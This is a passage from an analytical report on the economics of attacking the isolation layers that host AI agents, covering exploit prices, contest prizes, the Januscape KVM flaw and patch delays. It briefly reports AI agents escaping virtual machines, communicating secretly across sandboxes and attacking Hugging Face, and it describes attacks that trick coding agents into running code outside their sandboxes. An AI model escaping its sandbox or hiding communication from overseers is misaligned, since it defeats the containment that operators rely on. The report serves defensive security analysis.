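In the formula for the attacker's gain, market share affects the number of targets. Ease of attack affects the chance of success and the cost of the exploit, and the victim's importance affects the value of each target. A yearly total of zero-days mixes all of these together with improvements in detection, which can make an attack look more common even when attackers haven't changed what they do.

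The zero-days exploited in 2025 give some support to the idea that attackers follow market share. Of the 90 zero-days, 25 were in Microsoft products, 11 in Google's and eight in Apple's, according to SecurityWeek. These companies have enormous numbers of users, but they also make many products, so one would expect them to have more flaws anyway. Charrier and colleagues also counted 20 companies with one zero-day each, together more than a fifth of the total, which suggests that many attackers are willing to develop an exploit for a less common product.

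Value seems to explain much of attackers' interest in firewalls and other network and security equipment, which accounted for 21 of the 2025 zero-days. Far fewer people use any one firewall than use Chrome, but a firewall can give an attacker a way into a whole company. Attacks on this equipment are also harder to detect, because most of it can't run the monitoring software that companies put on their computers. For the same reason, Charrier and colleagues believe the count is too low.

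In one 2025 campaign, spies linked to China targeted technology companies' intellectual property, possibly including source code that could help them find new flaws. A state might value the source code in coding agents' sandboxes for the same reason, even if criminals couldn't sell it.

The effects of market share and ease of attack can be hard to separate, as they are on phones. Kaspersky found that 98% of known mobile malware in 2013 was for Android, but figures that Arce cites for 2016 give Android 41% of the phone and tablet market and Apple 32%. Market share could still explain the gap, because if every criminal picks the single best target, even a small lead can attract nearly all the attacks. Kaspersky gave Android's leading position as one reason and its openness, including the many unofficial app stores, as another, and either could produce such lopsided figures.

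The best evidence comes from products whose defences changed while they were still widely used. Attacks on Java fell after patching improved, and recorded zero-days in browsers fell after several years of work on browser defences. Ease of attack seems to have mattered a great deal in both cases. Neither case shows that market share is unimportant, since attackers might have ignored Java if few people had used it. A fair test would compare two products that were equally hard to attack and equally valuable but had very different numbers of users, and none of these cases comes close.

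### Attacks on VMware's hypervisor

VMware's ESXi is a hypervisor that companies install directly on their servers. None of the agent products compared earlier runs on it by default, but it is the best-known example of a hypervisor that criminals attack for money. Ransomware groups encrypt a company's data and demand payment to restore it. On an ESXi host they can encrypt the disks of every virtual machine at once, so one host may be worth as much to them as dozens of ordinary computers.

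They often manage this without escaping from a virtual machine. In February 2023 a ransomware wave called ESXiArgs hit thousands of ESXi servers left open to the internet, apparently through a flaw that VMware had patched two years earlier. In 2024 Microsoft reported that several ransomware groups were using a flaw in how ESXi identified administrators. These attackers got in through the controls companies use to manage their hosts. An operator could protect its agents from similar attacks on any hypervisor by keeping those controls off the internet and installing patches.

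The ESXi zero-days of 2025 are closer to the attacks an agent's sandbox has to withstand. That March, VMware's owner, Broadcom, patched three flaws that attackers were already exploiting. An attacker with administrator rights inside a virtual machine could combine them to reach the host. One flaw leaked information from memory, another gave control of the process that runs the virtual machine, and the third allowed an escape from that process's sandbox. Like the attackers who targeted Chrome, whoever used these flaws had to chain several together, and evidently thought the systems on the host were worth the effort.

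Charrier and colleagues attribute the continuing attacks on VMware's products to the high value attackers place on virtualization platforms. This fits the earlier example of crowded hosts, but ESXi is also popular, so attackers have many hosts to choose from.

None of these cases shows a criminal or a state breaking an isolation layer to reach agents. The closest case is the Hugging Face incident, in which OpenAI's agents were the attackers. The motives behind most zero-days are unknown, though, and SecurityWeek reported that investigators had linked fewer than half of those from 2025 to a particular group. An attacker might also have escaped onto a shared host for another reason and then found agents there.

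### Where the comparison with browsers fails

Chrome normally updates itself, and Google can fix it quickly. In one case, the Chrome team prepared and released a fix for a sandbox escape flaw in three days. Google has also shortened the time between adding a fix to its public code and delivering it to users from 35 days to an average of 18.

Operators who run an isolation layer themselves may take much longer to install a fix. Stone found that some Android patches took so long to reach phones that attackers could use publicly known flaws as if they were zero-days. A company running an old version of Firecracker is more like Java's users in 2013 than Chrome's users today.

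Attackers also start with different access. A browser may open any page on the web, and getting people to visit a malicious one can be very cheap. Barth and colleagues mention an earlier study that attracted a quarter of a million users for about $50. But the page doesn't directly control the visitor's rendering engine, so the attacker needs one exploit to take control of it and another to escape the sandbox.

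By contrast, an attacker who tricks an agent into running a program, or rents a sandbox from the same provider, can already run code inside the sandbox without an exploit. Browsers became much harder to attack because attackers needed to chain several flaws together, but this requirement offers less protection to a sandbox with only one strong barrier. Escaping from Firecracker isn't necessarily easier than escaping from Chrome, because the two expose different code.

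An attacker who rents a sandbox can't choose which customers share the host, however, because the cloud provider decides that. A malicious web page, by contrast, can be written for the employees of one company. A state that wants a particular company's data might have to rent many sandboxes before one starts on the right machine, or hijack one of the company's own agents. This limit matters less to a criminal who would accept any victim.

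Outsiders may also find it harder to notice attacks on agent hosts. Browser exploits run on victims' computers, where Google and antivirus companies sometimes catch them. An escape from a cloud sandbox runs on the provider's machine, which usually only the provider can examine. If the provider misses the attack or doesn't disclose it, it won't appear in yearly counts of zero-days.

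## What exploit prices show

Outsiders rarely see attacks on agent hosts, but some buyers publish what they will pay for exploits. If agents are making escapes more valuable, prices for exploits against Firecracker, gVisor or KVM should be rising. A few prices have risen, but a price also depends on who is buying, how hard the exploit is to build and what the buyer may do with it.

### What a price measures

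The most a buyer will pay for an exploit depends on how much money it would bring in. In the invented example of 1,000 targets, attacking a layer with 60% of the market brought in $600,000, so a rational attacker wouldn't pay more than that. The least a seller will accept depends on the work involved and on other offers. If the seller could collect a $100,000 bounty instead, the buyer and seller might agree on any price from $100,000 to $600,000.

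More users raise the top of that range because the exploit reaches more targets, but they don't necessarily raise the price. If ten researchers had exploits for the same layer, they would undercut one another and the price would fall towards $100,000. If only one person could break the layer, the price might be close to $600,000. A high price can therefore reflect heavy demand or good defences.

Some buyers don't care how many people use a product. In 2016 the FBI paid $900,000 for a way into one iPhone, according to *Confirmed Historical Prices of Offensive Vulnerabilities and Exploits* (2026), a collection of about 150 reported prices. AI research tools compiled the collection, so its figures are best checked against the court records, leaks and news reports it cites.

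The terms of a sale also affect an exploit's price, even when the number of people using the target software stays the same. The collection recounts how the researcher Charlie Miller tried to sell a Linux exploit to the US government. One agency offered $10,000. Another offered $80,000 if the exploit worked on a particular version of Linux, and eventually paid $50,000 without that condition.

Exclusivity also raises the price, because an exploit shared among several buyers is more likely to be noticed. For the same reason, brokers pay extra for a flaw that the product's vendor doesn't know about, as TrendAI's *Edge Under Siege* points out. A researcher who sells to TrendAI's Zero Day Initiative, which reports flaws to vendors, accepts less money in return for public credit and an assurance that nobody will use the flaw for spying.

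### Which prices to trust

Completed sales are the best evidence of exploit prices, especially when a court record or leaked contract confirms them. Contest prizes and bounties are also real payments, but the organisers set the amounts in advance. A broker's public offer is weaker evidence because it may be an advertisement, and the broker can turn down an exploit or pay less.

Advertised exploit prices can be very different from what brokers pay. Operation Zero, the Russian broker that the United States sanctioned, publicly offered up to $20 million for phone exploits in 2023. For the eight tools stolen from L3Harris it paid $1.3 million in total, or about $160,000 each, according to the collection. The $20 million was for a complete attack on a phone, and the eight tools may have been much less powerful, so these figures don't show that the broker pays less than 1% of what it advertises.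 But the public offer would still have been a badly wrong estimate of what it typically pays.

The collection contains no sales of escapes from Firecracker, gVisor or KVM, so any estimate of demand for them relies on weaker evidence, such as offers for escapes from other hypervisors.

### What brokers offer for a hypervisor escape

The best public evidence of demand comes from the broker Zerodium. *Zerodium $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits* (Paganini, 2019) reports that in August 2017 the broker offered up to $80,000 for an escape from VMware's ESXi. The offer had reached $200,000 by early 2019 and rose to $500,000 that March. The exploit had to work reliably on the default settings and give full access to the host.

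Zerodium's founder, Chaouki Bekrar, explained the change in SecurityWeek's *Zerodium Offers $500,000 for VMware ESXi, Microsoft Hyper-V Exploits*. He said government customers needed ESXi exploits, and he hoped more money would persuade researchers to look for them. Zerodium had left out Hyper-V because its customers had "low to no interest" in it, then added it after demand rose significantly.

Dellago, Simpson and Woods estimated in 2022 that brokers' advertised prices for exploits in general were growing by about 44% a year. At that rate, $80,000 in August 2017 would have become roughly $140,000 by March 2019, so the ESXi offer rose much faster than the market. The number of ESXi hosts is also unlikely to have grown sixfold in those 19 months, so exploit buyers' interest in ESXi seems to have changed much more than its popularity did.

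Zerodium planned to keep its offer at $500,000 for only a couple of months, then decide whether to lower it based on how many exploits researchers submitted. The offer was partly a way to find out how scarce the exploits were.

It isn't clear whether Zerodium still buys exploits. TrendAI includes Zerodium's prices only for historical reference. ForkLog reports that Zerodium's business model had become less competitive by the mid-2020s, because rivals had more money and because faster updates from Apple and Google shortened the time an exploit stayed usable.

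One of those rivals, Crowdfense in the United Arab Emirates, was offering $500,000 for an escape from ESXi or Hyper-V when TrendAI surveyed brokers' price lists in early 2026. Zerodium had offered the same amount seven years earlier. TrendAI's survey lists no price for KVM, Firecracker or gVisor. Crowdfense might still buy such an exploit privately, but it evidently hasn't advertised for one as prominently as Zerodium did for Hyper-V.

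Crowdfense also offers $100,000 for a Linux exploit that gives an ordinary program full control of the machine. Some of these exploits also work from inside a container. The gap between this price and the $500,000 for a virtual machine escape fits the view that a virtual machine is harder to escape than a container.

SecurityWeek's *Company Offering $30 Million for Android, iOS, Browser Zero-Day Exploits* reports a much larger offer, of up to $3 million from Crowdfense for a complete attack on Chrome that starts with a web page and ends with control of the device. Crowdfense offered hundreds of thousands of dollars for an escape from the browser's sandbox alone, which is closer to the price of a hypervisor escape. Like the sandbox escape, an ESXi exploit is only one part of an attack, because the buyer first has to get code running inside a virtual machine.

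### Prizes at Pwn2Own Berlin

At Pwn2Own, a contest held by the Zero Day Initiative, researchers break into fully updated products for cash. The rules are similar for many targets, so their prizes can be compared. The table shows the prizes offered for some targets in Berlin in May 2026, alongside prizes from 2025.

| Target | 2025 prize | 2026 prize | What happened in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft Hyper-V | $250,000 | $250,000 | No scheduled entries |
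| Chrome, including a sandbox escape | $150,000 | $175,000 | No scheduled entries |
| Edge, including a sandbox escape | $150,000 | $175,000 | One win |
| VMware ESXi | $150,000 | $150,000 | One win, one failure |
| Firecracker | $70,000 | $100,000 | No scheduled entries |
| containerd | $60,000 | $60,000 | No scheduled entries |
| Docker | $60,000 | $60,000 | No scheduled entries |
| KVM | Not a target | $50,000 | No scheduled entries |
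| OpenAI Codex | Not a target | $40,000 | Four successful attacks, one with a known flaw; one failure |
| Claude Code | Not a target | $40,000 | Four successful attacks, all with known flaws |
| Cursor | Not a target | $30,000 | Two wins |

(containerd is a program that runs containers. The Docker target was Docker Desktop in 2025 and Docker Engine in 2026.)

The Pwn2Own Berlin prize for escaping Firecracker rose by 43%. Childs (2026), in *Announcing Pwn2Own Berlin for 2026*, explained that AWS's co-sponsorship allowed the organisers to raise it. AWS wants researchers to report Firecracker's flaws, so the increase shows how much AWS was willing to help pay to learn about a flaw. It is weak evidence of what an attacker would pay to use one.

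The rise wasn't unusual either. The prize for Microsoft Office rose 50%, and the one for Ollama, which runs AI models on a user's own computer, doubled.

In 2026 the organisers also added a $50,000 bonus for anyone who escaped from a virtual machine on ESXi or KVM and then took control of another virtual machine on the same host. An attack like this would let one cloud customer reach another's agents. The winning ESXi entry earned the bonus, bringing its total to $200,000. The organisers didn't mention agents as a reason for the bonus, and Firecracker entries weren't eligible for it.

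These prizes depend partly on supply, because the contest pays less for later wins against the same target. The first successful attack on Codex earned $40,000 and the next two earned $20,000 each. A researcher whose flaw OpenAI already knew about received $10,000. Later exploits earned less even though Codex had the same number of users throughout.

### Why nobody attempted Firecracker

The full schedule in *Pwn2Own Berlin 2026* (Childs, 2026), published the day before the contest, lists 11 entries against coding agents and none against Firecracker. Ten of the 11 worked on stage. Breaking Firecracker would have paid at least two and a half times as much as breaking a coding agent, so the researchers' choice of targets suggests that Firecracker was much harder to break.

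A successful attack on a coding agent had to start from something an outsider might control, such as a web page or a code repository, and end with code running outside the agent's sandbox. An attack on Firecracker could start with the researcher's code already running inside the microVM. The attack on the coding agent achieved more in that respect, so if prizes followed how useful an attack is to a criminal, the coding agents might have had the higher ones. Their $30,000 to $40,000 prizes make more sense if the organisers expected these attacks to be easier.

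The lack of scheduled Firecracker entries is still weak evidence that nobody could break it. *Pwn2Own Finds an AI Problem of Its Own* (Security Point Break, 2026) reports that researchers submitted nearly 100 entries in the last 72 hours of registration, and that the organisers turned away people with working exploits for the first time. One group said it had prepared 86 flaws in products including Docker, which also had no scheduled entries. The published examples of rejected work don't mention Firecracker, but the organisers haven't released a full list. They planned to close registration for their next contest after 80 entries.

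Someone with a Firecracker exploit might also have preferred to sell it elsewhere or keep it. A prize can also go unclaimed for a while before several people win it. Pwn2Own offered money for ESXi exploits in 2024, but no one won until 2025, when two teams earned $150,000 and $112,500 (SecurityWeek, 2025).

Researchers escaped from containers in 2026 through the NVIDIA Container Toolkit, which lets containers use graphics processors. One contest entry won $50,000, another won $25,000 in a later round, and a third failed. An operator who uses containers because its agents need graphics processors could be exposed to flaws like these even if nobody can break containerd or Docker.

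### One hypervisor with several prices

A single prize reveals little about an exploit's value, as the rewards for KVM exploits show. Google first planned to pay $99,999 for a full escape in its KVM reward program, kvmCTF, according to SecurityWeek's *Google Expands Bug Bounty Program With Chrome, Cloud CTF Events*. When the program opened in June 2024, the reward was $250,000, five times the prize Pwn2Own offered for KVM two years later.

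Google's *Virtual Escape; Real Reward* (2024) sets out the rules. A researcher books time on a real server that runs a single virtual machine, then tries to attack the server from inside it. The flaw has to be a zero-day in KVM itself. Google also pays for attacks that fall short of an escape:

| Result of the attack | Planned in 2023 | Reward at launch in 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Full escape from the virtual machine | $99,999 | $250,000 |
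| Writing to any part of the host's memory | $34,999 | $100,000 |
| Reading any part of the host's memory | $24,999 | $50,000 |
| Writing to a limited part of memory | Not listed | $50,000 |
| Crashing the host | $14,999 | $20,000 |
| Reading a limited part of memory | Not listed | $10,000 |

The reward at launch was two and a half times the planned amount, and KVM's popularity can't have grown that much in the eight months or so between the plan and the launch. Part of the difference may be that the plan also covered recently fixed flaws, while the final program paid only for zero-days. Google also has more to lose than a contest organiser, because its cloud and Android both use KVM.

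The two programs also suit different researchers. At Pwn2Own, a contestant has three attempts of ten minutes each, on a date the organisers choose, and may lose the full prize if someone else goes first or the vendor fixes the flaw beforehand. With kvmCTF, a researcher can book a time when the exploit is ready. Even if the prizes were equal, many researchers would probably choose kvmCTF.

A third price comes from Vercel, whose sandboxes run on Firecracker and therefore on KVM. For two weeks in August 2026, Vercel (2026) offered up to $50,000 per report for breaking its sandbox, from a pool of $1 million. The top reward was for flaws that would let an attacker read or change another customer's data. Network filter bypasses and microVM escapes were both eligible, and Vercel based each reward on the damage the researcher could demonstrate.

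Firerun's *Vercel Confirms a KVM Zero-Day Found by Its Sandbox Bounty* (2026) reported that a researcher, Paulos Yibelo, had escaped a virtual machine and gained full control of the host, and was reportedly paid $50,000. Vercel's chief executive called the flaw a KVM zero-day, but its finders later placed it elsewhere in the Linux kernel. The flaw's location could greatly affect its price, because kvmCTF's $250,000 reward is only for flaws in KVM, but it would make no difference to an attacker who wanted the data on the host.

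This payment is the closest thing to a confirmed price for an escape from an agent sandbox. At least one researcher was willing to report an escape for $50,000, half of what Pwn2Own had offered for Firecracker three months earlier. The payment doesn't rule out a higher price from a broker, because Vercel had capped the reward and many researchers won't sell to brokers at any price.

### Whether widely used products cost more to attack

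Deployment directly affects some prices. TrendAI lists it among the things the Zero Day Initiative considers when it buys a flaw, along with the product's importance, the flaw's severity and whether the flaw works on default settings.

Chrome and Firefox are fairly good to compare because they do similar jobs. Crowdfense offers $1.5 million for a complete attack on desktop Chrome and $300,000 for one on Firefox, which has far fewer users. Pwn2Own offers $175,000 for Chrome and $100,000 for Firefox, a smaller gap. Both gaps are consistent with popularity raising the price, although Chrome may also be harder to break.

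Other comparisons point the opposite way. KVM had the lowest prize of the three hypervisors at Pwn2Own, and half the prize for Firecracker, which can't run without KVM. Crowdfense pays $100,000 for an exploit for Cisco's network equipment but $50,000 for one for home routers from D-Link, TP-Link or Netgear. Home routers are extremely common, but breaking into a company's network is usually worth more than breaking into a household's.

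Exploits can sell for low prices and still attract attackers. TrendAI argues that exploits for firewalls and similar equipment are cheap compared with the access they give, which makes them attractive to states. One example it gives is Ivanti Connect Secure, which lets employees reach their company's network from outside. It has only about 33,000 installations worldwide, yet attackers have used it in four major campaigns within 18 months. If Firecracker escapes became cheap because many people could find them, attacks could likewise increase.

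Comparing what brokers and contests pay for similar exploits gives a rough idea of how much secrecy is worth.

| Target | Pwn2Own prize, 2026 | Crowdfense offer | Offer divided by prize |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome on a desktop computer | $175,000 | $1,500,000 | 8.6 |
| Full control of a Linux machine by an ordinary program | $20,000 | $100,000 | 5 |
| VMware ESXi | $150,000 | $500,000 | 3.3 |
| Firefox | $100,000 | $300,000 | 3 |
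| Microsoft Hyper-V | $250,000 | $500,000 | 2 |

For phones, TrendAI puts the ratio at 20 to 40. The much lower ratios for hypervisors suggest that buyers of secret exploits are still far more interested in phones, which fits what spyware firms sell. The ratios are approximate, because Crowdfense's requirements may differ from Pwn2Own's and its offers aren't sales. They also leave out KVM and Firecracker, the two contest targets that matter most for agents in the cloud.

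### Whether agents have changed the price

None of these prices isolates the effect of agents. Google greatly increased its reward for KVM exploits before most of the growth in E2B's sandboxes. The Pwn2Own prizes for containerd and Docker stayed the same from 2025 to 2026, while that growth continued.

Vercel said it offered its bounty because agents need to run untrusted code. This is direct evidence that agents can lead a company to spend more on finding flaws, but a single bounty can't show whether the price of an escape is rising. The clearest new prices are for coding agents themselves, which had no category at Pwn2Own in 2025. These prices show demand for attacks on the agents, and some of those attacks may not involve a flaw in a shared isolation layer.

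A better test would compare what the same buyer offers, on the same terms, for exploits against layers that many agents use and against similar layers that few agents use. Pwn2Own comes closest, since its Firecracker prize rose while its ESXi and Hyper-V prizes didn't, but AWS's sponsorship undermines the comparison. AWS may have paid because agents had made Firecracker more important to its business, but Childs wrote only that the company wanted to "get into the fray". The prize would be more informative if it kept rising without a sponsor's help.

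It would also help to know how many people can build each exploit. The Zero Day Initiative could publish how many registrations it receives for each target, including those it rejects. If Firecracker's prize rose while more researchers brought exploits for it, growing demand would be a likelier explanation than a shortage of people who can build them.

Another useful measure would be the price of an escape compared with that of a break-in from outside. At Zeroday.Cloud, a 2025 contest that the security company Wiz held with AWS, Microsoft and Google Cloud, the prizes for attacks on Docker, containerd and the Linux kernel were $30,000 to $60,000, SecurityWeek reported. An attack on Nginx, a program that runs websites, could earn up to $300,000. Part of the reason is presumably that an attacker can use an Nginx exploit from anywhere on the internet, but must already be running code inside a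 container to escape from it.

Agents make that first step much easier, so if they are changing what attackers want, the price of escapes should rise relative to the price of web server exploits. Tracking the ratio of the two prices would also remove much of the general rise in exploit prices, which affects both.

The strongest public sign that agents had raised demand for isolation exploits would be a broker adding Firecracker, gVisor or KVM to its list and saying customers had asked for it, as Zerodium did with Hyper-V. Even then, it would be hard to know whether the customers wanted agents' data or something else on the same hosts.

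## What cheap automated bug-finding does to the incentives

The price of an escape also depends on how many people can build one, and AI models are taking over much of the work of finding flaws. As that work gets cheaper, attackers may be able to afford exploits for isolation layers that used to have too few users to be worth attacking. Defenders have the same models, though, and attackers can't rely on flaws that defenders find and fix first.

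### When an exploit costs a tenth as much

In the invented example of 1,000 targets, an exploit cost $400,000, and a layer with 20% of the market wasn't worth attacking. Suppose the cost falls to $40,000 and nothing else changes.

| Layer's market share | Expected income | Gain with a $400,000 exploit | Gain with a $40,000 exploit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | $600,000 | $200,000 | $560,000 |
| 20% | $200,000 | −$200,000 | $160,000 |
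| 5% | $50,000 | −$350,000 | $10,000 |
| 4% | $40,000 | −$360,000 | $0 |

If five layers each have 20% of the market, an attacker can now buy exploits for all five for $200,000 and earn $1 million. The exploits cost only $160,000 more than if everyone used the same layer. Making attacks unprofitable this way would require at least 25 equally popular layers, each with its own developers and reviewers.

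Spreading deployments across several isolation layers could still deter attackers if every victim took a lot of work. Suppose each target takes $900 of effort. After that expense, attacking a layer with a 20% share brings in $20,000, which doesn't cover the cost of even the cheap exploit, while a 60% share brings in $60,000, which is enough. Cheap exploits therefore help attackers most if they can also automate the work that follows the break-in, and AI may well make that work cheaper too.

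Costs probably won't fall evenly either. Suppose a well-defended layer with 60% of the market still costs $400,000 to break, while two others with 20% each now cost $40,000. An attacker could spend $400,000 on the popular layer and make a profit of $200,000, or spend $80,000 on the other two and make $320,000. Cheap bug-finding could therefore shift attackers' attention from the most popular layer to the weakest ones.

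### Signs that exploits are getting cheaper

Nobody seems to have published the current cost of developing an escape from KVM or Firecracker, so the fall to $40,000 is an assumption. But AI models can clearly do some of the work. The security company Trail of Bits reported in *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents* (August 2026) that a current model had escaped an ordinary virtual machine but not Firecracker in the time it was given. OpenAI's agents found virtual machine escapes and previously unknown software flaws while testing the company's own defences, according to The Hacker News' *OpenAI AI Agents Demonstrate VM Escapes and Secret Cross-Sandbox Communication* (2026).

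Most criminals lack the large amount of computing power that OpenAI used and the early access that Trail of Bits had to a model built for security work. The Firecracker result fits the argument that a small isolation layer is easier to defend, but a single failed attempt can't show whether a longer search would succeed.

Researchers also kept finding serious flaws in KVM during 2026. The best documented is Januscape, which became public in July. Lukoshko (2026), in *Januscape and Bad Epoll*, notes that Hyunwoo Kim, who found it, had already reported an escape from KVM on Arm processors. In October, Cimpanu (2026) covered another KVM escape, PwnEscape, in *Risky Bulletin*. A month later, KBY Technologies' *KVM CVE-2026-99312* (2026) described a flaw that let some virtual machines on AMD processors reach the host's memory. It isn't clear how much AI contributed to these discoveries.

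The Pwn2Own hacking contests have also drawn many entries. After turning away researchers with working exploits in Berlin in May, the organisers scheduled more than 60 entries for Ireland in October, including more attacks on phones than ever before (full list in Zero Day Initiative's *Pwn2Own Ireland 2026*, 2026). Contestants in Ireland won $1,262,000 for 98 zero-days, according to Gibson's *TrendAI Zero Day Initiative awards over $1,2m at Pwn2Own* (2026), compared with $1,298,250 for 47 in Berlin, according to Security Point Break.

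That works out to about $27,600 per flaw in Berlin and $12,900 in Ireland. The contests had different targets, so the gap doesn't mean that flaws lost half their value in five months. Ireland's targets included printers and smart-home devices, and Kovacs reported in *Google Pixel 10 Exploits Earned Hackers $560,000 at Pwn2Own* (2026) that nearly half the money went to exploits for one model of phone.

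Payments for a single target better show how a surplus affects prices. In Berlin, Kim combined two flaws to take full control of a Red Hat Linux machine from an ordinary user's account. The first person to do this could earn $20,000, but Kim went in the fourth round and earned $5,000. Researchers who face cuts like this, or can't get into a contest, may report their flaws for little or no money, but they also have more reason to try selling to a broker. More discoveries help defenders only if the flaws reach someone who will fix them.

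### Januscape

Januscape, officially CVE-2026-53359, is a flaw in KVM on Intel and AMD processors. It could allow someone who controls one virtual machine to take over the host and every other virtual machine on it. The faulty code dates from August 2010, so the flaw existed for almost 16 years.

Kim demonstrated it as a zero-day in kvmCTF, Google's reward program for KVM flaws, according to SecurityWeek's *Linux Kernel Vulnerability Allows VM Escape on Intel and AMD Systems*. Google paid $250,000 (Ars Technica, *Google pays $250K for Linux vulnerability allowing guest VM escapes*, 2026), which was the program's top reward and five times the reported payment for the Vercel escape a month later. But Google had set the amount in 2024, so it doesn't show whether escapes had since become easier to find. SecurityWeek's article credits Kim with the discovery and doesn't mention AI.

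Lukoshko, the lead architect of the Linux distribution AlmaLinux, wrote that nearly all cloud hosts were affected. But in *Januscape vulnerability CVE-2026-53359 mitigations available*, an article for Ubuntu users, Arnold (2026) told cloud customers that they weren't affected if their provider didn't let them run one virtual machine inside another (nested virtualization). Both can be right, because a host may contain the faulty code without giving its customers any way to reach it.

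The attacker also needed administrator rights inside the virtual machine, which cloud customers usually have on machines they rent. Cozystack's *Security Advisory — CVE-2026-53359 ("Januscape")* (2026) warned users of its cloud software that nested virtualization was on by default, so a malicious customer would already meet both conditions. On Red Hat Enterprise Linux and related distributions, an ordinary user on a host could also use the flaw to take full control of it, even with no virtual machines running.

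A Firecracker service that didn't let customers run their own virtual machines inside its sandboxes wouldn't have been exposed to attacks from there, even though it relied on KVM. But a sandbox company that runs Firecracker on rented virtual machines needs a cloud that allows nested virtualization. Another customer of that cloud could have attacked the host underneath the sandboxes without entering one.

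Accounts of the exploit code differ as well. Cozystack wrote that the flaw became public "together with a working exploit", although its list of risks implies that an attacker would still need one to take over a host. Arnold wrote that the published code could crash a host and that some reports claimed a full exploit existed. *Januscape Linux VM Escape Flaw Affects Intel and AMD Systems* (Underhill, 2026) reports that Kim released only the crash demonstration and said the full escape would stay private for the foreseeable future. Trail of Bits also found no public exploit.

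The most likely explanation is that Kim had a full escape, which the top reward required, while the code everyone else could download only caused a crash. Even a crash would have stopped every customer's virtual machines on the host. The University of Wisconsin–Madison knew of no attacks using the flaw when it warned its staff (UW–Madison's *Cybersecurity Announcement* (2026)).

### How long operators waited for the fix

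Linux developers added the fix to the kernel's main code on June 19, but most operators run a distribution, a packaged version of Linux whose maintainers adapt and test each fix before releasing it. The table shows when the fix became available, counting from the public announcement on July 6.

| Version of Linux | Fix available | Days after the announcement |
|---|---|---|
| Main development code | June 19 | −17 |
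| Stable kernels | July 4 | −2 |
| Debian 13 | By July 5 | −1 or earlier |
| AlmaLinux, test version | July 6 | 0 |
| Debian 12 | July 18 | 12 |
| Debian 11 | July 26 | 20 |
| Ubuntu 24.04 and 14.04 | August 12 | 37 |

Debian released the fix for Debian 13 in *DSA-6381-1*, which the security company Security Arsenal was already discussing on July 5, and the fix for Debian 12 in *DLA-4688-1*. CERT-FR, the French government's security team, dates the Debian 12 update to July 18 in *CERTFR-2026-AVI-0929* (2026) and the Debian 11 update to July 26 in *CERTFR-2026-AVI-0957* (2026). AlmaLinux usually follows Red Hat, but its technical committee decided to release this fix before Red Hat did.

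Five days after the announcement, Arnold listed the fix as pending for every version of Ubuntu. The August dates come from Ubuntu's *USN-8630-1* (2026) and *USN-8634-1* (2026). Some specialised Ubuntu kernels may have received the fix earlier.

Delays in delivering fixes weaken the argument that a shared isolation layer lets one fix protect everyone. KVM's developers fixed the flaw once for all its users, but the fix reached Debian 13 before the announcement and Ubuntu 24.04 more than a month after it. An attacker who spotted the change in the public code on June 19 and understood its purpose could have had up to 54 days to prepare an attack on Ubuntu hosts. AI models make it easier to check every such change for signs of a security fix.

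Operators whose customers didn't need nested virtualization could protect themselves in the meantime by turning it off. But Cozystack's *Fixing CVE-2026-53359 (Januscape) and CVE-2026-46113 on Talos Linux* (2026) explained that some machines running Talos, a Linux distribution for hosting containers, silently ignored the commonly suggested setting. An operator might therefore have thought a host was safe when it wasn't. Installing the real fix meant restarting each host, which interrupts its virtual machines unless the operator moves them first.

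EGI SVG's *Linux kernel “Januscape” vulnerability* (2026) required sites in a European network of research computing centres to patch their machines, apply a workaround or shut down affected services by the start of July 15. Sites that did none of these risked suspension. The deadline was much too early for some distributions, so a site that used Debian 12 or Ubuntu 24.04 could not have relied on the normal update.

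Distributions also have many other flaws to fix. The Debian 13 update covered 25 numbered flaws, including Januscape. In October the maintainer of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, planned a single release to fix 22 known flaws, according to the blog that carried Arnold's article. A distribution that fixes one flaw quickly may also be slow to fix the next. On November 21 KBY Technologies reported that Debian's stable releases still lacked a fix for the newer KVM flaw on AMD processors.

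Trail of Bits concluded that adapting fixes for older distributions takes too long and that operators should assume any distribution without rapid updates is vulnerable. That seems right for hosts that run strangers' code, although frequent updates mean more restarts and a greater chance of breakage.

### How soon someone else finds the same flaw

Cheap automated bug-finding can shorten an exploit's life, because a defender may find the same flaw and fix it. In RAND's 2017 study, outsiders found 5.7% of the flaws a private group held in a typical year. *Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) reports a much higher rate. It covers more than 4,300 flaws in software such as Chrome, Firefox and Android, and estimates that at least two people independently found 15% to 20% of them within a year.

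RAND measured how often the public found flaws that a skilled group was keeping secret, while Herr and colleagues measured how often more than one person reported the same flaw in popular software, where bounties draw many researchers to the same code. A secret KVM exploit is probably closer to RAND's case, but kvmCTF and other programs now give people more reason to look for the same flaw.

The table shows what these rates would mean for a stockpile if they stayed constant and exploits stopped working only when someone else found the flaw. The last two rows are invented to show what much cheaper searches could do.

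| Flaws that others find each year | Time until half the stockpile is gone |
|---|---|
| 5.7% (RAND) | About 12 years |
| 15% (Herr and colleagues, low estimate) | About 4 years |
| 20% (Herr and colleagues, high estimate) | About 3 years |
| 50% | 1 year |
| 90% | About 4 months |

Both studies used data from 2016 or earlier, when searching for flaws depended on the time of a few skilled people. AI models allow many more searches, and people who use the same few models on the same code may tend to find the same flaws. Contestants used an already known flaw in five of the ten successful attacks on coding agents at Pwn2Own Berlin. That suggests frequent rediscovery, but coding agents are new products that many people were studying at once, so the rate for KVM could be much lower.

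Januscape's age of 16 years fits RAND's rate better. If others found 5.7% of flaws each year, about 39% would survive that long, but at 20% a year only about 3% would. But one flaw that became famous partly for its age is hardly a fair sample, and someone may have found it earlier and kept quiet.

The benefit of rediscovery also depends on how many flaws are left. Suppose an attacker has an exploit for one of ten flaws in an isolation layer that current tools can find. If defenders find and fix five at random, they have an even chance of removing the attacker's. If the layer has 1,000 such flaws, their chance is one in 200. This is another reason to keep an isolation layer small. It also makes the run of KVM discoveries in 2026 hard to interpret, because researchers may be finding a large share of the remaining flaws or only a small one.

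If rediscovery does become fast, having several isolation layers could deter attackers again. Suppose an attacker in the invented example works through all the targets at a steady pace over a year. A $40,000 exploit for a layer with a 20% share brings in about $16,700 a month, so it pays for itself in about 2.4 months. An exploit for a layer with a 60% share does so in about 24 days. If defenders reliably fixed each flaw within two months of the first attack, only the larger layer would still be worth attacking.

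This doesn't help much against an attacker who can hit every target in a weekend. A fix two months later would be a much bigger setback for a spy who wants to keep returning to the same hosts than for a criminal who has already taken everything worth selling.

### What the PHP flaws show about patching

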